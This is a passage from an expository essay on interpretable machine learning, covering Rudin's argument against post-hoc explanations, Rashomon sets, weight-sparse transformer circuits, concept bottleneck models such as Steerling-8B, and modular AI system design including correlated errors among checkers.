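A common alternative is to train an opaque model and then build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, people should instead use interpretable models from the start.

Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation of a model can't be completely faithful, meaning that it can't describe exactly what the model computes. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person relying on it can't tell which. Even close agreement may be misleading about how the model works. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores and found that race helped to reproduce them, but in Rudin's view this did not show that COMPAS used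 race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

Rudin's argument applies only to explanations that are supposed to stand in for the whole model, which is how people often use explanations. A statement can be true of a program without reproducing it. The specification of the seL4 kernel, for example, leaves out much of what the code does, yet the proof shows that the code always satisfies it.

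Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the simpler models helped the team find mistakes in the data and their assumptions, and correcting these improved accuracy far more than changing the method did. A readable model is also easier to combine with other information. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

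Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which the organisation must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That would be close to a ban, because although CORELS can prove this for rule lists made from given candidate rules, nobody can prove it for every kind of model that a person might find readable.

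Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing time and expert work to build, and that companies have a commercial reason to keep models secret. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods that search for the smallest model took significantly longer to train.

### Rashomon sets

Why should a short, accurate model exist at all? Rudin does not claim that nature is simple. Her answer starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one. If F is a class of models, L(f) is the error of model f, and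 f* is the model with the least error, then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

where ε is the extra error that people are willing to accept.

If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions that guarantee this, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates the reasoning with balls packed into the set. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. Suppose also that k non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set. Each ball contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of its centre. These k models are different because the balls don't overlap, and they are all accurate because they lie inside the Rashomon set.

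The argument depends heavily on the first supposition, because if no simple model performs nearly as well as the complicated ones, the number of good complicated models makes no difference. The argument also doesn't include a way to find the simple model, which is why programs such as CORELS matter. People can seldom measure the set of good models directly, but Rudin suggests treating similar scores from several unrelated methods as a rough sign that it is large.

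Noise in the data makes this more likely. Two people with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model can predict both correctly. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), complicated models do worse on new cases when data are noisy, so analysts move to simpler classes of models. The paper says that a larger share of the models in these classes is nearly as good as the best one, and it proves for one kind of regression that adding noise to the inputs increases this share.

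A reader can also conclude less from one good model when there are many others. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different ways of fitting generalized additive models could give equally accurate results with contradictory curves. A curve therefore shows what the model does, but it is weak evidence of how the world works. They also found that models using very few of the available facts could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly, so the shortest model isn't always the best choice.

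### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin argues that very sparse models do about as well as opaque ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, found this in 442,067 people's answers to an American health survey. They trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, and the AUCs all fell between 0.8395 and 0.8440. An explainable boosting machine, an additive model much like Caruana's, reached 0.8430. The highest AUC came from a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new one. It took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, compared with 0.1 seconds for the boosting machine.

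The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. Two of the survey's items, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often result from the illness the model is supposed to detect. Including them raised every model's AUC by about 0.05.

The readable model also helped the researchers see where an inequality came from. It detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Deleting every term that mentioned sex still left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other facts carried much of the same information. Adjusting the terms and each sex's starting value reduced the gap to 1 point. But narrowing the gap didn't require a readable model, because using a different cut-off for each sex worked about as well and also worked for opaque boosted trees.

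Simple models do less well on other datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and boosted trees 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224, a decision tree 0.448 and boosted trees 0.638.

Rankings based on more datasets show the same pattern. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods for tabular data by Elo rating, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. It found that boosted trees were still strong, that neural networks had caught up with them, and that foundation models did best on small datasets. By October 2026, foundation models were well ahead. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 41 entries on 142 datasets. Its leader is rated 1,429 and the best linear model 908, so the leader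 should beat the linear model on about 95% of datasets. Elo ignores the size of each win, but the margins were also large. On average, the linear model fell short of the best method on each dataset by 29%, and the leader by 8%.

These results refute any general claim that simple models lose no accuracy. They are weaker evidence against Rudin's narrower claim, because none of the 41 entries is an explainable boosting machine or an optimised rule list. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because he had only linear models and crude decision trees in mind. Still, the loss varies between datasets, and nobody should assume it is zero. Her milder proposal, to measure how well the interpretable alternatives perform and publish the result, is therefore easier to defend than the ban.

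### Images and language

Rudin's theory implies that her case for simple models is weaker outside tabular data. Rearrest is a noisy outcome, while the presence of a chair in a photograph is fixed by the image. Without noise, the Rashomon set may be much smaller, so there is less reason to expect it to contain a simple model. She acknowledges that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

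The inputs also differ. Unlike a person's age, the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. An additive model of a photograph would have a curve for each pixel, and each curve would add the same amount for a given brightness whatever the neighbouring pixels showed. Moving a chair slightly in the photograph would change many of the inputs. The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it, and language tasks require a great deal of stored knowledge.

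Rudin describes a partial remedy for images. Her colleagues gave a neural network a final layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network might identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The comparisons determine the answer rather than explain it afterwards. But a person can read only the last step. The layers that compute how alike two heads are remain an ordinary neural network, and making them easier to follow means simplifying that network.

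### How much a person can follow

Even for tables, a model's form doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objects to calling rule lists and linear models interpretable as a class. On the strictest definition, a model is interpretable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. A list of 10,000 rules fails this test. A neural network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters, so someone with a calculator can work through it in a few minutes. Lipton concludes that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than compact neural networks.

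Lipton also considers a looser definition, which requires each part of the model to make sense by itself. Caruana's pneumonia model does well by this definition. Few people could keep all 56 terms in mind, but a doctor can inspect them one at a time, much as Turing's checker could check the columns of a sum one at a time. However, the definition requires meaningful inputs, and a part can still mislead. Lipton's example is the weight a linear model gives to flu vaccination. It can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since these affect both who gets vaccinated and who falls ill.

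Rudin would agree with much of Lipton's objection. She says there can be no single definition of interpretability. The penalty λ in CORELS exists because older methods might use 200 conditions where five would do. The objection applies mainly to people who call a model interpretable because of its type, without checking its length or asking anyone to use it.

### Experiments with apartment prices

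*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two facts about each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. The predictions were nearly always identical, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

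The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, each person judged twelve more. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. Those who could see the two-fact model were clearly the best at guessing their model's predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model followed theirs, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the predictions.

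The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the models' mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). They also gave worse price estimates for the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results.

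In the other two experiments, seeing the weights did not always make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates. Those who sathe weights were no longer worse at correcting the mistakes. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and tested this on 800 more people. Half of them saw a message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the weights again did worse (p < 0.001), but there was no significant difference among those who did get it.

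The participants were members of the public who were paid $1.00 to $2.50 for the task, and all the models were linear models of apartment prices. Doctors or judges working with rule lists might behave differently. Even so, the results show that people who can see how a model works can still miss its mistakes. Hoare's argument depends on a reader who looks for faults, and these participants were busy estimating prices. The researchers were looking for faults when they designed the test cases. They read the weights, saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and knew at once what kind of apartment it would misprice.

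## Neural networks trained to be simpler inside

Nobody has found short rules that handle language or images well, so some researchers keep the neural network and restrict how training can wire it. An ordinary network is dense, meaning that each neuron connects to nearly every neuron in the next layer. Many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes their activity hard to describe. According to the superposition hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger network with far fewer connections. If so, training the larger, sparser network directly might produce one that people can understand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) disputes the premise that neurons in dense networks are hard to describe, and reports that neurons in existing networks already have concise descriptions.

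### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A transformer is the kind of network used in most language models. It reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a row of numbers, called channels, which every layer can read and add to. Layers of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, alternate with layers of neurons, which combine the channels of a single token into new values.

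The team trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest values in each table of weights to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can use only a few channels, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

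To measure whether this made the models simpler, Gao and his co-authors wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model, using a program to search for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average value over the training text. The set had to reach a loss of 0.15. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%.

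The units left after pruning form a circuit, a small connected set said to carry out one behaviour. The units are its nodes and the nonzero weights between them are its edges. The team measured a model's interpretability mainly by the number of edges, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well.

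Making a model sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

A Python programmer can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

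1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. Where the text has to close, an attention head gives most weight to the token that the first neuron marked, which is the opening quotation mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there to the current position.
4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

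A programmer might well have written the same procedure. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit, so the researchers were optimistic that someone could find it without knowing the task in advance. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day.

Python lists go between square brackets and can contain other lists, so the code may need one closing bracket or two. Another circuit determines which. A few channels mark each opening bracket, and an attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far to measure how deeply the lists are nested. If this average is above a threshold, a later head makes the model predict two closing brackets.

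The circuit can misclassify long nested lists because it averages over tokens. With b opening brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to b/n. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among 10 tokens, giving 0.2, and a flat list has one among 10, giving 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens and still has only two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit classifies it as flat.

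Gao and his co-authors predicted from the circuit that the model would make errors on long nested lists, and that stray opening brackets in a comment would make it treat a flat list as nested. Both predictions were correct, and the first held even in the full model before pruning. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

This is what we would expect from Hoare's argument. The dense models had the same flaw, but a reviewer would probably have found it only by chance during testing. In the sparse model, people could read the procedure, see that it used an average where it needed a count, and work out which inputs would make it fail. These readers were also looking for faults, unlike most of the people who estimated apartment prices.

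The bracket circuit is less tidy than this account suggests. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out parts with another 1,217. They thought the circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task. Hoare's reader could check a whole design for faults of any kind, but a reader of these models mostly has to start by choosing a behaviour to examine.

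### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think that better software could narrow the gap but that scattered weights will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore consider it infeasible to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, this way.

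The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the size limit and the amount of computing required as unsolved problems.

In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI called its work on sparse models "a very ambitious bet". It hopes to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and to look for the same patterns in larger dense models. It has also begun linking sparse models to existing dense ones. But it says more capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description", in which case no amount of engineering would produce a circuit small enough to read.

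### Whether a circuit is faithful

A circuit may produce output similar to the model's without being faithful to what the model computes, like the separate explanations that Rudin criticised. It is extracted from a network that normally runs with all its other parts active.

Gao and his co-authors checked that the circuit could do the task with the rest of the network frozen, and that the network did the task badly without the circuit. They acknowledged that these checks are weaker than a method called causal scrubbing. It requires performance to stay the same when researchers swap two values of a node that are equivalent under the explanation, or when they replace the value of a node that is irrelevant under it with any value that node takes on ordinary text. Their circuits did not fully meet this standard.

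*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input, and if training prepared the model for that kind of change. Pruning has trouble meeting the second condition because nothing in training prepares a transformer to run with nearly all its parts frozen. Its behaviour in that state may therefore reveal little about its normal behaviour.

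In February 2026, a researcher on a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic published a replication that gave a concrete example of this worry. It tested models trained on simple stories on three tasks in English. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than dense ones, but on the task of telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but further tests showed that they could misrepresent the models they came from.

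One test of pruning used a nonsense task. In the real task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home" and has to continue with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation is "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A model trained on stories has no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The real task took only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but pruning should have found no circuit for the nonsense task. Choosing which parts to freeze is itself a form of training, and a search over thousands of parts can assemble a behaviour that the full model never had.

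Another test compared pruned circuits with the full model on new kinds of sentences. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. The pruning used only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed either by using the first person's sex or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people are the same sex. The full model was right on 89% of the mixed sentences and 81% of the same-sex ones, so it cannot have relied on the second method alone. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that met the target, but many of these circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-sex sentences. An auditor who read one of those circuits would have wrongly predicted that the full model fails on such sentences.

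Individual nodes could also change their meaning. One node distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the full one.

Unlike OpenAI's work, the replication set the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. The author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although with averages the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. The author cautioned that the results are evidence of a problem with the pruning and only weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The author suggested comparing sparse and dense models again with a better pruning method.

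Until someone does, the 16-fold figure is uncertain because it depends on pruning. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger. The circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the full model on lists much longer than those used to find it, and a circuit that was merely a product of pruning would have been unlikely to do that.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. For one weight, the predictions changed most at the words "import" and "from", which Python programmers use to load other code.

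To score a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid. If L is the loss of the intact model, L₀ the loss without the weight, and L₁ the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies, then

recovery = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L).

A weight counted as explained if restoring it where its rule applied recovered at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would recover all the damage without explaining anything. The researchers then tested the rules on new text, first on one sample and then, more strictly, on ten.

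| Model | Nonzero weights explained, one new sample | Nonzero weights explained, ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the single sample, 17–35% of the weights in sparse models had a working explanation, against 5–9% in dense models. The stricter test lowered all the figures but widened the relative gap. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Of these two, the sparse model had about six times as many explained weights. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved some of the percentages by up to 30 points, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

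These results are evidence for sparse training that doesn't rely on pruned circuits. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights tested had no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Their rules could test only nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to something like "this passage is about a person" would count as unexplained even if it had a simple role.

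Another way to simplify a network is to limit how many neurons are active at once, without constraining the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons but used only 8 of them for any token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to guess which new passages would activate that neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

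Limiting active neurons may also require a smaller increase in model size than limiting weights. The researchers estimate that going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. However, the model is tiny. Its circuits have a median of 12 neurons, and the researchers obtained them by setting all other neurons to zero, the step that caused trouble in the replication.

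### Concept bottlenecks

Sparse training is meant to simplify every step of a network, while a concept bottleneck model concentrates on the last step. One part of the network turns the input x into scores for a list of named concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a second part makes the decision from those scores, ŷ = f(ĉ). A network for identifying birds might score "black wings" and "medium-sized" before choosing a species. Training requires the correct concepts for each example as well as the correct answer. If f is a weighted sum, a person can see how much each concept contributed to the decision, as with a scoring system.

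People can also correct the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the network that an X-ray shows bone spurs. The network then uses that answer to make its decision.

The weak point is that a concept's score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose scores of 0.91 and 0.93 both mean that a bird has black wings, but training has produced 0.93 mainly for crows. The second part of the network can use the difference to recognise crows, and someone reading "black wings: yes" would not know. Researchers call this leakage. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ its score and Y the correct answer, there is leakage about the answer when

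I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A score can also leak information about another concept on the list.

Accurate concept scores do not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that keeps only the concepts known to be irrelevant to the answer. If the network's scores for those concepts still predict the answer better than their true values do, the scores contain leaked information. One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls ad hoc.

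A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one called ECBM had by far the lowest leakage, 0.0017 on one measure and zero on the other. Its leakage was low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concept scores.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary. A list of concepts for classifying animals that omits "scales" makes it hard to recognise reptiles, and real lists nearly always omit something useful. A network restricted to the listed concepts will therefore be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training that allows leakage but still makes the network respond properly when people correct its concepts. He adds that when the list is incomplete, even a network without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions.

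This is a reasonable compromise for a radiologist who wants accurate answers and a way to correct them. It is less useful to an auditor who needs to know whether a decision depended on something forbidden, such as a patient's sex, because a number named for something else could carry that information. The auditor would then be reading names that don't fully describe the numbers the network uses, so one of the conditions behind Hoare's argument would fail.

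### A concept bottleneck with 8 billion weights

Concept bottlenecks have scaled much further than sparse weights. Guide Labs announced an 8-billion-weight language model in *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen and colleagues published the details in August. They built a list of more than 33,000 concepts by having software tag millions of documents and merge similar tags, then trained another program to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

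Just before the model chooses a token, it replaces its internal state h with a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ comes from the named concepts, û comes from a much larger set of unnamed concepts learned in training, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score for each possible token also splits exactly into three parts. Anyone can see how much a concept such as "sports" raised or lowered a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress that concept to change what the model writes.

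Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, adding the concepts changed performance only slightly, and the difference did not grow across a thousandfold range of computing power. These results are much more encouraging than those for sparse weights, and they weaken the common assumption that making a language model's parts readable must reduce its performance.

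Madsen and colleagues also report that their measures of interpretability improve as models grow. One of these measures needs care. "Concept contribution" is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts and not from the leftover part, ignoring plus and minus signs:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |leftover|).

If the three parts were 1, 8 and 1, the concept contribution would be 90%, but named concepts would account for only 10%. A high concept contribution therefore does not mean that a person can state the reasons for an output.

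Leakage can happen here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The concept's reported contribution would be numerically exact, but its name would leave out the gender information. To discourage this, they train the model partly on the correct concept labels instead of its own scores.

Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many weights as the sparse models that researchers could still read, but a much smaller share of its computation is simple. The concept module holds 4% of the weights. Most of the rest belong to a transformer that isn't constrained to be simple, and which recognises what a passage is about. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A reader can see how much "sports" contributed to a word, but not how the network computed its score for "sports".

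## Dividing an AI system into modules

Sparse training and concept bottlenecks change the inside of a single network. Engineers can instead leave each network opaque and divide the work among several parts, so that an auditor can check one part at a time and read what the parts pass to each other. How much this helps depends on where the boundaries go. Hoare's Mark II had many parts, and it failed because they all needed the same store and none was responsible for it.

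### Hiding a decision behind an interface

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. For example, the line "Simple code works" also yields "code works Simple" and "works Simple code".

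The conventional division followed a flowchart. One module read the lines, another made the rotations, another sorted them and another printed them. These modules shared tables in memory, with four characters packed into each unit of storage. In Parnas's alternative, each module hid one design decision from the others. A storage module held the lines, and other modules had to call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line 5.

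If somebody decides to pack the characters differently, every module in the flowchart version has to change, because they all read the tables, but only the storage module changes in Parnas's version. The two versions might produce the same running program, but they differ in how much a person needs to know to work on one part. A reader of the flowchart version has to know something about the sorting, rotating and reading modules to understand the printing module. Parnas thought such a system would "only be comprehensible as a whole", though he called this a subjective judgement. He concluded that it is "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart.

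An interface contract is a Hoare triple for a whole module: it states what the module's users must supply and what the module will deliver if they do. An auditor can test a module against its contract without examining the rest of the system, and an auditor who trusts the contract doesn't need to examine the module's internals. The contract should guarantee no more than users need. Parnas criticised his own rotation module for guaranteeing its results in a particular order, which ruled out a simpler design that produced them already sorted.

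Contracts on small pieces can sometimes guarantee something about an entire program. *Local Reasoning for Global Properties* (Tratt, 2026) gives the example of data races, in which two parts of a program run at once and interfere with each other's data. The programming language Rust gives every piece of data an owner and has rules about what other code may use it. The compiler checks each piece of code against those rules, and if every piece passes, the program has no data races (except through code marked as unsafe). Tratt took under five minutes to make the software that builds his website run in parallel, and it worked the first time. In other languages, he had learned to expect weeks or months of obscure crashes. The guarantee covers only one kind of fault, but it is dependable because the compiler rejects any program that breaks the rules.

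### When the parts are learned

Learned models rarely have contracts like this. A car's vision network ought to report every pedestrian, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) points out that people turn to machine learning exactly when they can't write the desired behaviour as ordinary program logic. The interface can then specify the form of the output, such as a number between 0 and 1, but not what the number will mean for every input.

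Sculley and his co-authors call the result entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input shift, training may change the weight that the model gives to all the others. The same thing happens between models. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives scores twice as high as the true probability, and a second model, trained on those scores, holds payments that score above 0.8. When the fraud team corrects the mistake, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.45 and no score can exceed 0.5. The second model then stops holding payments, even though the fraud model has improved and still outputs a number between 0 and 1. Sculley and his co-authors suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old scores until somebody has checked the new ones, which means using stale scores in the meantime.

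They also warn that improving one model can make a group of models worse. Suppose three models vote on ten payments. Model A is wrong on payments 1, 2 and 3, model B on 4, 5 and 6, and model C on 7, 8 and 9. Each model is 70% accurate, but no two are wrong on the same payment, so the majority is always right. C's developers then improve it so that it is wrong only on payments 1 and 4. C is now 80% accurate, but it shares one mistake with A and another with B, so the majority's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

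A diagram of the system may not show these dependencies. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, and feedback loops between systems connected only through the outside world, such as two companies' share-trading models. Their paper draws on experience at Google and doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Interactions among controllers can also cause accidents when every controller works as designed, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes from this that checking every component cannot replace checking the system.

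### Ten steps and three checkers

Suppose a system performs a task in ten independent steps, and each step is right 99% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In general, t steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s:

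H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s = 0.5, a system that is right 99% of the time at each step completes about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes about 693.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that p stays constant and that no step repairs an earlier mistake. If only the first assumption is dropped, a system of ten steps that are each right 99% of the time succeeds between 90% of the time, when no two steps fail on the same case, and 99% of the time, when all ten fail on the same cases. The 99% figure for each step is doubtful, however, because developers usually measure a part on clean test inputs, while in use it receives whatever the earlier parts produced.

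Sinha and colleagues showed how far a model's accuracy on a single step can differ from its accuracy over a long task. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models also made more mistakes when the researchers inserted mistakes into the models' earlier answers. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

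Correlated errors do far more harm when parts are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. If three checkers each miss one fault in a hundred, and their errors are independent, all three miss the same fault only one time in a million. If they have the same blind spots, they all miss it one time in a hundred, which is ten thousand times as often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, warns that redundancy breaks down when agents share a base model, training heritage or prompting.

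Buying models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of that correlation comes from the measure itself, which subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. When an event turns out differently from what all the models forecast, their errors all have the same sign.

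### What an inspector can read in a self-driving car

A traditional self-driving system is a sequence of modules. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path for the car. An inspector can read the data passed between modules, such as an entry describing a cyclist 20 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres a second and probably about to turn left.

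The United States National Transportation Safety Board relied on records of this kind after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The readable boundary between perception and prediction let investigators explain the failure precisely, but it was also part of the cause. Discarding old positions becomes dangerous only when the labels keep changing, so the rule looks harmless to anyone who studies perception or prediction alone.

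Boundaries between modules also lose information. A box labelled "pedestrian" doesn't record that the person is looking at a phone or waving the car through unless it has a field for that, and the planner can't recover what the list leaves out. An end-to-end system avoids this by training everything together, from the sensors to the driving, so that training can adjust every part in response to a driving mistake. Its layers pass each other embeddings, which are long rows of numbers with whatever meaning proved useful in training. An inspector can't read these numbers, although they can encode details such as the phone or the wave.

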